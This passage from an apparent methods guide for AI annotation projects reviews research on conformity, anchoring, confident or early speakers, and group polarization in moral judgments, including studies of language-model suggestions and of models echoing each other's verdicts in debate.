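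Conformity may also depend on whether people give their own judgment first. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, report replicating the original asymmetry with 242 people. When they asked another 483 people for an initial judgment before showing them the majority's, both kinds of majority changed the final answers. These results come from the abstract of a withdrawn conference talk, so they need confirmation. If they hold up, recording an initial label does not protect annotators from conformity and may expose them to it in both directions.

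People who disagree with a deontological majority may also be easier to move. Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022) quotes a paper by Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, which found that people with utilitarian inclinations conformed more often and to a greater degree than those with deontological ones. A deontological majority would then win over more dissenters than a utilitarian majority of the same size, even if participants trusted both equally. For annotation, it is safest to assume that a displayed majority can shift labels in either direction.

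### Reasons added to numbers

Projects that show other annotators' labels sometimes show their comments too. Kelly and colleagues (2017) examined both numbers and reasons in what Fedorov describes as one of the first experiments on moral conformity online. Participants read about either a family that eats its dead pet dog or passengers in a sinking lifeboat who throw an injured man overboard. They rated the action from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable).

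In the first experiment, with 592 people, some participants also read that 58 or 65 earlier participants had called the action acceptable, while others read that the same number had called it condemnable. They did not learn how many people had been asked. For both stories, those who read "condemnable" gave ratings about 1.3 points higher than those who read "acceptable". Neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of people who had seen no number.

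In the second experiment, with about 1,000 people, the number came with a typical comment. Some comments gave a reason, for instance that the passengers had no right to decide who should be thrown off. Others expressed emotion, such as outrage at a barbaric murder. Comments that gave reasons moved ratings toward the stated view by an average of 1.1 points for the dog and 0.9 for the lifeboat, while emotional comments moved them by 0.3 and 0.1. In the first experiment, the number alone had moved ratings by an average of about 0.6 for each story.

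Adding a reason to a number therefore seems to make it more persuasive, while adding an emotional comment may make it less so. The difference between reasons and emotional comments is solid because the second experiment tested it directly. The comparison with numbers alone is weaker because it is between two experiments with different participants. Everyone who saw a comment also saw a number, so the study cannot show how persuasive the reasons would have been on their own.

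### Resistance and lasting change

Some people resist a majority more than others. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) studied people who faced a majority in favor of torturing suspected terrorists. According to Capuano and Chekroun's summary, 170 students gave their opinions in an online chat and in private. They conformed more in public, so part of the change was probably for show, but the majority's influence still showed in their opinions afterwards. Students who held their view as a moral conviction resisted more, both publicly and privately.

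A moral conviction is an attitude that a person sees as grounded in a basic difference between right and wrong. Skitka (2021) reviews research on such attitudes and describes them as comparatively immune to the influence of peers or authorities. People who hold them also tend to see them as objectively true, but this does not make them more reliable annotators, since someone can be deeply convinced of a mistaken view. If conviction helps annotators resist a displayed majority, the remaining dissent will come mostly from those who feel most strongly. Milder doubts will go unrecorded, although they may be just as well founded.

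Conformity can also outlast the situation that produced it. Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues (2023), in *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, asked students to choose repeatedly between the certain loss of 10 pandas and a 50% chance of losing some other number, from 10 to 30. Other students made the same choices about saving pandas. Participants then guessed what a group had chosen and learned from feedback that the group was either cautious or risk-seeking. When they chose for themselves again, they had moved toward the group's preference. This first analysis included 360 people, and the shift remained three days later among the 138 who also passed the checks in a second session.

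Jiang and colleagues designed the delay to distinguish temporary pressure from a norm that people have adopted as their own. The result favors the second explanation. Simply answering twice could not have moved one set of people toward caution and the other toward risk. But participants had guessed the group's choices dozens of times with feedback, far more training than an annotator gets from glancing at a few earlier labels. And a change that lasts three days can still be conformity, because nobody had given these students a reason to prefer one gamble over another.

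### Showing annotators a running tally

A running tally displays the labels an item has received so far, for example "4 harmful, 1 acceptable". The experiments with displayed numbers suggest that a tally would change some labels without adding information about the item. In Fedorov's first two experiments, the effective majority shifted about 9% of answers. Chen and colleagues found an effect of similar size on everyday disputes. A tally might have less effect in some settings, since Lisciandra and colleagues found no conformity when people only read others' answers on a screen.

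Suppose that 30% of annotators would privately call a reply harmful, but a tally in favor of "acceptable" lowers the share who say so by nine points. The project then records 21% and misses almost a third of the dissent. Agreement between annotators also rises, which makes the labels look more reliable even though they are less informative.

The case for showing an annotator a tally of her colleagues' labels is strongest when they may know something she doesn't. The tally can help her notice a sentence she overlooked, or show her how colleagues read an unclear rule. But a project can get most of this benefit in other ways. If the rule is unclear, the project can clarify it in the guidelines. If the annotator may have made a mistake, it can ask her to look again without telling her how others answered. When there are only two possible labels, she could infer from this request that others chose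 the opposite one, so the project should also send it for some randomly chosen items on which everyone agrees. If colleagues have noticed something relevant, the project can show her their reasons without the count.

A project that still wants to show annotators a tally should collect each annotator's label first and keep it even if she changes her mind. This preserves what she thought before she saw the majority, though if Hennig and Rebholz are right, it will not stop her from conforming. Removing names, as Delphi procedures do, would not help, because a tally has no names. To measure the tally's effect, the project can hide it on a random share of items as a retest control, ask for a second label on those items too, and compare how often annotators switch toward the majority with and without it.

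## The influence of confident members and early answers

Unlike a tally, a group discussion rarely gives every annotator's label equal weight. If one member is more confident than the others, talks for most of the discussion or answers first, the label the group records can end up much closer to hers than to anyone else's.

### Influence weights

A simple model treats the group's answer as a weighted sum of the members' initial answers:

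group answer = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the ratings that three members gave alone, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their influence weights, which add up to 1. Suppose three annotators rate the harmfulness of the painkiller reply at 3, 5 and 9. With equal weights, the group's answer is the average, 5.7. If the annotator who said 9 has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, the answer is 0.6 + 1.0 + 5.4 = 7.0. In a project that counts 7 or more as "harmful", the unequal weights change the label even though the initial ratings are the same.

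One discussion is not enough to work out the weights. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 would also turn 3, 5 and 9 into 7.0, and would mean that the annotator who said 9 had no more influence than the one who said 5. Researchers therefore need many groups, and use regression to estimate how much the group's answer rises when a given member's initial rating is one point higher.

A member with a large weight did not necessarily have too much influence. The annotator with a weight of 0.6 may have been the only one to notice that the user had mentioned a child. The model also cannot describe discussions in which the final answer falls outside the range of the initial ones, unless some weights are negative. For example, three people who start at 6 may persuade one another to answer 8.

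### Confidence, talk and speaking first

A member can gain influence by sounding sure, talking a lot or speaking first. The same person often does all three, which makes the effects hard to separate.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to isolating confidence. One group saw what share of the forum's users on each side had sounded certain, but saw no arguments and no count of how many users took each side. Their judgments weakened 10.6% of the time, twice the control group's rate. The rate was 18.5% when the participant's own side was the less certain one and 5.3% when it was at least as certain as the other. Because the displays reported how certain real users had sounded, participants on the less certain side may have had the weaker case and doubted it more readily, which could explain part of that gap. When another group also saw how many users took each side, the opponents'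 certainty no longer had a clear separate effect.

On factual questions, researchers can check whether the more influential members are also more accurate. *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) compared the most and least accurate members of online teams. The most accurate member had more influence, especially when the gap in accuracy was large. Among teams with similar gaps, her influence also depended on how confident she was relative to the least accurate member, so teams made less use of her knowledge when she was less confident.

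Talking a lot can earn a reputation for competence. O'Reilly's *People Are Swayed by a Dominant Personality* describes an experiment in which Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had groups of four students solve math problems from a business school admission test. According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, students thought the most talkative members were the smartest, even when those members had offered more wrong answers. The leaders' college admission scores were no higher than everyone else's. According to Anderson, dominant people had spoken first and nobody had questioned them, so speaking order may have mattered as much as the amount of talk.

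Groups could correct undeserved influence if they learned who had been right. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) simulated groups whose members, after each discussion, changed how much weight they gave one another based on how wrong each had been. After 100 discussions, members who spoke later tended to have more weight, perhaps because they had already heard the others and adjusted their own answers. Equal weights worked best when all the members were good at the task or all were bad at it. Annotators who discuss moral labels rarely get such feedback, because nobody can tell them afterwards who was wrong, so a talkative member may keep undeserved influence for as long as the group works together.

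### Anchoring on an early answer

Anchoring means that a judgment stays too close to the first number or answer a person saw or heard, even if it was irrelevant to the question. For example, an annotator who would have given a 5 on her own hears a colleague say "nine", starts from there and adjusts down only to 7. Anchoring differs from conformity because it can happen even if she doesn't want the colleague's approval or think he knows better. The two are hard to tell apart in a real group because the first answer always comes from a person, whom the others may also want to please or may trust.

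An early answer can also come from a language model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 annotators to label the themes of remarks from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccination in New York. Some annotators saw a model's suggested labels before choosing their own. They chose labels significantly closer to the model's but did not work faster. The suggestions may have anchored them, or they may have trusted the suggestions, which they generally rated as helpful.

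In the New York data, annotators who saw suggestions were also more confident in their answers. This is a problem for a group that treats confidence as evidence, because when two annotators who saw the same suggestion both feel sure, their confidence may come from the suggestion.

Older studies of group discussion suggest that the first speaker has unusual influence. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1987 study in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' combined initial opinions did. But the first speakers in that study had chosen to go first, and people who do so may be more assertive throughout the discussion.

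Stelmakh and colleagues randomized who was asked to open the discussion of 1,544 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Reviewers had already scored the papers independently, from 1 to 6. For about half of the papers, the researchers asked the most favorable reviewer to go first, and for the rest they asked the least favorable one. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in. Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group of papers and 2.76 in the second.

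The conference accepted 21% of the papers with a favorable opener and 25% of those with an unfavorable one. This difference is in the opposite direction from an anchoring effect and was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ranged from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances with a favorable opener to 1 point more, so a large anchoring effect is unlikely.

Committing to a score before the discussion may have protected reviewers from the influence of the opening message. Being able to read one another's reviews may also have helped, because the opening message was then not the first opinion they saw. The trial cannot show whether either of these mattered, because every reviewer scored the papers first. Reviewers' scores still converged, by about the same amount in both halves of the trial. Recording initial labels may therefore reduce the advantage of speaking first without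 preventing convergence.

### Answers given one after another

Early answers should matter most when people have not committed to an answer and each can see what came before. Suppose two of five annotators privately think a reply is harmful and three think it is acceptable. They label it in turn, and each follows her own view unless one label is ahead by at least two votes, in which case she copies that label. If the two who think it harmful go first, the other three copy them, and the project records five votes to none for "harmful". This happens in only one of the ten possible orders. The other nine give the majority's label, but three of them make it look unanimous.

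Researchers cannot tell from a single sequence of answers how much the outcome depended on luck, because they don't know how it would have gone with a different start. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the process with separate groups. In the simpler of their two experiments, they randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten parallel "worlds" and asked for their opinions on 20 statements. They picked unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers, on which few people had firm views. In eight worlds, participants saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and their answers updated the display for the next person. In the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

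On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be supporters in at least one world and less likely in at least one other. The pattern of party support among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the pattern among everyone who followed, compared with 0.18 for the pattern in the two worlds without influence. Squaring these correlations shows that the early answers accounted for about 45% of the variation and the answers given without influence for about 3%. Who happened to answer early therefore mattered far more than what people thought of the issues by themselves.

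Moral labeling would probably show a weaker effect. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which opinions were easy to change, and they worded every question to remind participants of their party. Annotators who judge a cruel reply usually have some view of it already and no group to side with. As *The marginal majority effect* points out, participants also saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead looked the same as a huge one. An annotation tool that displays only "current label: harmful" would have the same flaw.

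Answering last can also affect a person's judgment. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) found that people whose vote would tip a group into punishing someone were more likely to vote for punishment than other voters, even with the same information about the others in the group. These pivotal voters also judged the person more deserving of punishment. A fifth annotator who sees two votes for each label knows that her vote will decide, and might label differently for that reason.

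The order of answers also affects language models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), pairs of models assigned blame in 1,000 disputed cases from the forum that Chen and colleagues used. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66% of cases, and GPT-4.1 later changed only 3% of its verdicts. When GPT-4.1 answered after seeing Claude's verdict, they agreed in the first round on almost 90% of cases. When Claude answered after seeing GPT-4.1's verdict, they agreed on 40%, less than when they answered at the same time.

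GPT-4.1 therefore appeared to resist influence under one procedure and to conform under the other. Each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied its odds of choosing that verdict by about 9, compared with about 5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and close to 1 for Claude. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Projects can avoid this problem by collecting the first label from each model or person separately.

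### Groups of three at two conferences

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) estimated influence weights in three-person moral discussions. The analysis covers 3,288 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver.

The Buenos Aires audience judged four cases: siblings who have consensual sex, parents who smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding the family, a couple who end a pregnancy at 20 weeks, and researchers who delete an AI program that has asked them not to. The Vancouver audience judged the AI case and a company that lets parents select embryos for traits such as height and intelligence. Each person first rated alone, on scales from 0 to 10, how acceptable the action was and how confident they were. Groups then had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating, or to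 write an X if they could not. The speakers told them that agreeing brought no advantage. Only in Buenos Aires did everyone then give a second private rating.

Navajas and colleagues estimated the weights by sorting each group's members into lowest, middle and highest by their initial ratings. In both studies, the middle member had the largest weight on the group's answer, and that weight grew with the member's confidence. Groups were less likely to agree when their initial ratings were far apart, and more likely to agree when the middle member was confident and the lowest-rating member was unsure. Agreement was also more likely in Buenos Aires when the highest-rating member was unsure, but this made no detectable difference in Vancouver.

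Navajas and colleagues call people who are sure of a moderate view "confident grays" and conclude that these people mediate between the extremes. The second private ratings in Buenos Aires offer some support for this. In groups that agreed, the initial rating of the member at one extreme helped to predict the second private rating of the member at the other, and the link was stronger when the middle member was confident. The link was absent in groups that failed to agree.

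But the middle member can have a large weight without acting as a mediator. Between 34% and 56% of participants, depending on the case, chose 0 or 10, so many groups must have had two members close together and one far away. The middle member then belongs to the majority. If a group starts at 0, 9 and 10 and settles on 9, its middle member has all the weight, but the members at 9 and 10 may simply have outvoted the one at 0. Navajas and colleagues tested this and found that groups with evenly spaced ratings, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed more often than lopsided ones. That favors mediation, though they acknowledge that evenly spaced ratings tend to converge slightly more even without contact. They also measured confidence without manipulating it and did not record who spoke first or longest, so confident moderates may have had better arguments or simply talked more.

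The extra weight of the middle member can make a group's answer more moderate or more extreme. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, initial ratings of 3, 5 and 9 give 5.5, slightly below the plain average of 5.7. Initial ratings of 0, 9 and 10 give 7.0, well above the plain average of 6.3. A group with lopsided ratings can therefore polarize without any member adopting a more extreme view.

In the private ratings from Buenos Aires, group polarization occurred in 41.1% of the debates and depolarization in 42.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average rating did not move in the remaining 16.4%. Depolarizing moves were larger on average (1.49 points) than polarizing ones (1.11 points).

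The difference in size is partly due to the limits of the scale. A group that averages 9 can move outward by only one point but inward by several. Any move toward the opposite side also counts as depolarization, so a group that goes from 6 to 3 is scored as depolarizing by three points even though it ends further from the midpoint than it started.

To measure how much ratings change without discussion, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the four Buenos Aires cases twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. On the second reading, ratings that had been below 5 rose by an average of 0.27 points, and those above 5 fell by 0.15. In the real debates, the net move toward the middle was about 0.18 points, calculated by multiplying the share of moves in each direction by their average size. Rereading might therefore account for much of the net depolarization, though group averages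 should drift less than individual ratings.

Among participants with extreme ratings, 12.8% changed their minds without contact and 45.5% did so after a discussion, so rereading does not explain how many people changed their minds. The two samples were not strictly comparable, since the students were younger than most of the conference audience and participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. Still, a gap of more than 30 points is hard to attribute to age. Two minutes of discussion changed many individual judgments, even though polarization and depolarization were about equally common.

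### When confidence is a useful signal

Confidence is useful on factual questions if people who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. Suppose one annotator is 90% sure that the dose in the painkiller reply exceeds the official maximum, and two others are each 60% sure that it does not. If their judgments are independent and their confidence is accurate, the first annotator's odds are 9 to 1 that the dose is too high. The other two have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, that it is not. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 that the dose is too high, so the group should side with the minority. Confidence-weighted voting is based on this idea. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) found that real groups use their members' confidence, but weight members more equally than this method does.

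A project can test whether its annotators' confidence deserves this trust by comparing their answers with the official maximum dose. No such reference exists for whether an adult's freedom to know the dose outweighs the danger to a few users, so a project can compare an annotator's confidence only with other judgments, her own or other people's. Among the 98 students who rated twice, the more confident ones changed their ratings less, but the correlation was only −0.14 (about 2% of the variation). Even a perfect correlation would show only that more confident people are more consistent. Checking confidence against other annotators' labels would reward agreement with the majority.

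Weighting moral labels by confidence would also favor extreme views. In the study by Navajas and colleagues, people who chose ratings near the ends of the scale were generally more confident than those near the middle, although 29.4% of those who chose a 5 rated their confidence at 8 or higher. Suppose the annotators who gave 3, 5 and 9 rate their confidence at 6, 4 and 10. Weighting their answers in proportion to confidence (0.3, 0.2 and 0.5) raises the group's answer from 5.7 to 6.4. The annotator who gave 9 may be more confident because the danger seems obvious to her, or because she has not considered the other side.

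Discussion also raised confidence, even when groups did not agree. In Buenos Aires, confidence rose by an average of 0.52 points among people whose groups agreed and by 0.21 points among those whose groups still disagreed after two minutes. Projects that use confidence ratings should therefore collect them before participants have any contact with each other.

A labeling project could also ask annotators for two confidence ratings, one for the facts and the wording of the rule and one for the moral judgment. It can check the first rating against items with known answers and give more weight to annotators who prove accurate. The second is worth recording because it describes the annotator's opinion, but it is a poor reason to give her label more weight.

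## Group polarization: when discussion strengthens a shared leaning

Discussion can also strengthen a group's initial view, which is called group polarization. This happened in the painkiller example, where the five annotators' average rating was already above the middle of the scale and rose further after discussion.

Group polarization requires only one group, whereas "polarization" in everyday English usually means that two camps have moved apart. Group polarization can also drive two camps apart if the members of each talk only among themselves.

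Group polarization also differs from convergence. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, separate the two with a pair of formulas, which in simplified notation are:

polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × side

convergence = s₁ − s₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the group's average before and after discussion, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how far members typically are from that average. "Side" is +1 if the group started above the middle of the scale and −1 if it started below. For example, three annotators might start at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they finish at 7, 8 and 9, they have polarized by one point without converging. If they all finish at 7, they have converged, but their average has not moved. In data from several hundred groups, Luskin and colleagues found only a modest correlation, 0.36, between polarization and convergence.

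A group's recorded answer can also shift while its members' private views stay the same, as in Keshmirian's experiment. Psychologists call the difference between the members' initial average and the group's decision a choice shift.

### From risky shift to group polarization

Research on the effect began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT. He gave participants short stories about people facing a risky choice. In one, Mr. A, an engineer with a secure but modestly paid job, is offered a job at a new company that would pay more and might make him a part owner if it survives. Participants chose the lowest odds of survival, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which they would advise him to accept. They answered alone and then discussed the case in groups. The groups tended to accept lower odds than their members had alone.

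This "risky shift" surprised psychologists because research from the 1920s and 1930s had suggested that groups were less extreme than individuals. People's private answers, as well as the group's decisions, were riskier after the discussion, and in some studies the private answers were still riskier two to six weeks later.

Later experiments showed that discussion could strengthen leanings other than a taste for risk. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) describe several in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they did not, and both attitudes grew stronger. Myers and Bishop (1970) had people talk with others who held similar racial attitudes, and the gap between the more and the less prejudiced groups widened. Myers and Arenson (1972)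 found that groups that were cautious to begin with could become more cautious after discussing stories like Stoner's. By the time Myers and Lamm reviewed the field in 1976, psychologists had settled on "group polarization" as the general name.

Brauer and colleagues count more than 200 studies that found group polarization, but they add that it occurs only if all members of the group lean the same way at the start.

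### Pooled arguments

Persuasive arguments theory, which Burnstein and Vinokur developed in the 1970s, explains polarization by what members learn from one another. Each member knows some of the arguments on an issue and leans toward the side for which she knows more. When members of a group that leans one way share their arguments, most of the new ones each member hears will favor that side.

Suppose three annotators are judging the painkiller reply. All three know one argument that it is harmless, namely that the maximum dose is printed on every packet. Each also knows two arguments that it is harmful, and no two annotators know the same ones:

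- The first has noticed that the user mentioned a child, and that the reply does not say how long to wait between doses.
- The second knows that many cold medicines contain the same drug, and that heavy drinking can make the usual maximum unsafe.
- The third knows that tablets come in different strengths, and thinks that a worried parent may not read past the number.

Each of three annotators starts with two arguments for "harmful" that the others lack and the same single argument for "harmless". After they pool their arguments, each has six for "harmful" and one for "harmless". If their ratings reflect the balance of arguments, all three should rise, even though nobody has yielded to the others.

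The theory does not always predict polarization. If all three had known the same two arguments for "harmful", they would have learned nothing from the discussion, and the balance would have stayed at two to one. If they had shared two arguments for "harmful" and each had known a different one for "harmless", they would have pooled three arguments for "harmless" against two for "harmful", and the group should have changed sides. The initial ratings could be identical in all three cases. In practice, groups may rarely change sides like this, because people tend to voice the arguments that support their own view, so the three arguments for "harmless" might never come up.

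Polarization of this kind is not necessarily a mistake. Each annotator in the first case has learned four relevant things about the reply, and these may justify a more confident rating. The risk is that the group's arguments are one-sided. Three people who lean toward "harmful" have mostly thought about what could go wrong, and a fourth who leaned the other way might have given six reasons for "harmless" that none of them had considered.

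### Comparison and group identity

Social comparison theory holds that people want to be somewhat better than average on whatever their group values. An annotator who cares about protecting users may rate the painkiller reply 7 and consider that strict. When she hears that her colleagues also gave it a 7, she learns that she is only average, so she raises her rating to 8. If the others do the same, the group's average rises. Conformity alone would not have this effect. If every member moved to the group's average, their ratings would converge but the average would stay the same.

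If polarization comes from arguments, it should occur when people learn others' arguments but not their positions. If it comes from comparison, learning the positions should be enough. According to Brauer and colleagues, experiments have found polarization under each condition. The finding that positions alone can polarize people suggests a further problem with showing annotators a tally. On a graded scale, the tally may push people who already agree with the majority to a more extreme rating, as well as sway those who disagree.

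In 1977, Sanders and Baron proposed that social comparison motivates people to shift and arguments merely make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977) replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone could adequately explain the shift. Isenberg (1986) reviewed the evidence from both camps in a meta-analysis and concluded that both processes contributed to polarization and that each could operate without the other.

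Arguments seem to matter more than social comparison when a question has a demonstrable answer, the group wants to get it right and people answer in private, and less when the question is one of judgment, the group wants harmony and people answer publicly. Discussions of moral labels usually involve judgment and public answers, so comparison probably plays a larger part in them than in discussions of facts.

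Another explanation, self-categorization theory, is that people who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the view they take to be typical of it and exaggerate how far this view is from a rival group's. The direction of the shift should therefore depend on the rival. A moderately strict team of annotators would become stricter if it compared itself with a lenient team, and more lenient if it compared itself with a very strict one. In an experiment by Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), participants settled on riskier positions for dilemmas that invited risk and more cautious ones for dilemmas that invited caution. This fits the theory, but the other two explanations would predict the same pattern.

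### Repeating one's own view

Brauer and colleagues suspected that repeatedly stating an opinion also makes it more extreme, and designed an experiment to separate the effects of speaking and listening. They formed 35 groups of four students whose members were on the same side of five political issues, such as job programs for inner-city youth. The students met in pairs 15 times. At each meeting, one spoke for up to 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened without replying, and then they switched. The schedule varied how often each student spoke about an issue and how often she heard about it, with almost no correlation between the two.

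At the end, the students rated all the issues on a 29-point scale, whose extremes were 14 points from the middle. After adjustment for initial differences, their ratings were 5.8 points from the middle on the issues they had discussed and 4.8 on the others. Each additional time a student stated her view added 0.09 points. Each additional person she heard from added 0.21 points, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The number of times she heard about an issue had no detectable effect.

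The students spoke about each of the five issues 2.6 times on average. At 0.09 points each time, this comes to about a quarter of the one-point difference between discussed and undiscussed issues. This rough estimate suggests that repetition contributes to polarization but does not account for most of it.

In a second experiment, groups of three talked more freely for 16 minutes. One member had secret instructions either to repeat or to avoid repeating the others' arguments. Each additional statement of a view added 0.44 points in the groups with a repeater and 0.14 in the others. The difference was clearly significant only after the researchers excluded one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue. Brauer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument.

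Repeating a view can have this effect even without a group. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) found that people's attitudes became more extreme the more often they stated them. An annotator who explains the same verdict on dozens of similar replies might therefore drift toward harsher ratings while working alone. If control annotators only give a second rating, researchers would mistake any such drift for an effect of contact with other annotators. A better control would have annotators write out their view as often as group members state theirs, with nobody reading it.

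### Groups split into equal camps

The argument and comparison theories both predict polarization when everyone in a group leans the same way. To tell the theories apart, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, tested groups split into two camps of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. They reasoned that if members compare themselves with their own camp, each camp should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow. If members respond to arguments, the gap should shrink, because each camp hears many new arguments for the other side.

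In two experiments with 455 students, the gap between the camps shrank greatly. The usual polarization also occurred, but it was small by comparison. Both can happen at once because polarization is a shift in the average of the whole group, not a change in the distance between camps. Suppose three annotators start at 2 and three at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after the discussion the first three are at 5 and the others at 7. The gap has fallen from seven points to two, while the average of all six has risen from 5.5 to 6, a little further from the middle. Vinokur and Burnstein call the shrinking of the gap "depolarization", although it can occur while the group's average polarizes.

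The gap closed less on popular topics. The argument theory predicts this too, because both camps will already have heard most of the arguments. For annotation, this suggests that mixed groups will converge more on new questions, such as whether a chatbot should state a maximum dose, than on old ones such as abortion.

The experiments count against the prediction that opposed camps move apart. They are weaker evidence that arguments brought the camps together, because students may have compared themselves with the whole group instead of their own camp, or compromised to be agreeable. Either would also close the gap.

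### Mock juries and two Colorado cities

Two studies come close to moral labeling because their participants judged how much punishment someone deserved or took sides on contested public questions. The first, *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), used more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. Jurors gave individual judgments before deliberating together.

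When jurors rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization would predict. But when they judged in dollars, the verdicts were systematically higher than the median juror's figure before deliberation. Sunstein and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which people find arguments for a larger award more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one.

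Part of a severity shift could also come from averaging, because dollar amounts have no upper limit. Suppose six jurors start at $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $1 million. Their median is $150,000, but their average is $325,000. A jury that awarded the average would more than double the median, even if no one made an argument. Averaging cannot explain every shift, since mock juries sometimes set awards higher than any member favored at the start.

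Deliberation also made dollar awards even more erratic than those of individuals, although six jurors might be expected to cancel out one another's whims.

Most annotation projects use a scale with fixed ends, so the severity ratings are the better guide. They suggest that discussion would raise the ratings of replies that already seem harmful and lower those of replies that seem mild, leaving fewer in the middle. Anyone who saw only the final labels would think the annotators had found most cases clear-cut. But a jury has to agree on a verdict, so some of the change may be a choice shift that jurors would not have maintained in private.

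For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants met in groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The later *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that views within each side also became more alike. Opinions became more extreme and more uniform even when people stated them anonymously, so participants were not just trying to impress one another.

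The sample is small, and two cities are a weak basis for a general rule. Rereading alone probably does not explain the shift, because the 98 students who rated moral cases twice without discussion in the study by Navajas and colleagues moved slightly toward the middle, while the Colorado groups moved away from it. The anonymous answers do not show whether people moved because they heard better arguments, wanted to be good liberals or conservatives, or took their neighbors' agreement as a sign of being right.

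### Deliberative polls

Other discussions of contested issues show little or no polarization. The largest body of evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and assign people at random to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues with a moderator and put questions to experts from different sides. They fill in a confidential questionnaire before and after the process, and nobody asks them to vote or reach agreement.

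Luskin and colleagues analyzed 21 of these polls, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The group's average became more extreme in 45.4% of them. The average change, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, was about 0.2 points toward the middle. Members' views became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the average change was again small. These group-level changes were small even though individual answers moved by about two points on average.

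Luskin and colleagues argue that these results show people weighing the merits of each issue, because social pressure would have produced much more polarization. But one would also expect a rate near 50% if many people had no firm opinion and gave somewhat different answers each time. Their formula also shares a weakness with Navajas and colleagues' scoring, because both count a group that crosses the middle as moderating, however extreme it becomes on the other side.

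In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two online polls that Meta helped to organize, one about the metaverse with 6,342 people and one about rules for generative AI with 1,529. Both polls had a control group that answered the two questionnaires without joining the discussions, and the answers within these groups consistently grew more alike. Among people who took part in the discussions, answers grew more alike on some questions and further apart on others.

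Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the order of participants' answers, from lowest to highest, changed. They used Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is the share of pairs of participants who kept their order minus the share who reversed it. If three annotators go from 3, 5 and 9 to 6, 5 and 9, two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is 1/3. If everyone moves up by one point, τ is 1. Discussion lowered τ relative to the control groups on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second.

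Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that participants reconsidered their views instead of drifting together. It is suggestive, but people confused by new information would also change places. The analysis also looks at the spread of answers across all participants, so it does not show whether individual groups moved further in the direction they already leaned.

For a third poll, held with American colleges in 2021, a language model coded 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward supporting it, especially when speakers gave good justifications. Whether the arguments were new to the discussion made no comparable difference. This fits poorly with the theory that people shift because they learn new arguments. But the participants had all read briefing materials, so they may already have known most of the arguments, and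 the model could code only whether a point was new to the group, not to each listener. People who had not spoken on a topic shifted almost as much with the group as those who had, so repeating one's own view cannot fully explain the shift. These findings are all correlations, and the poll had no control group.

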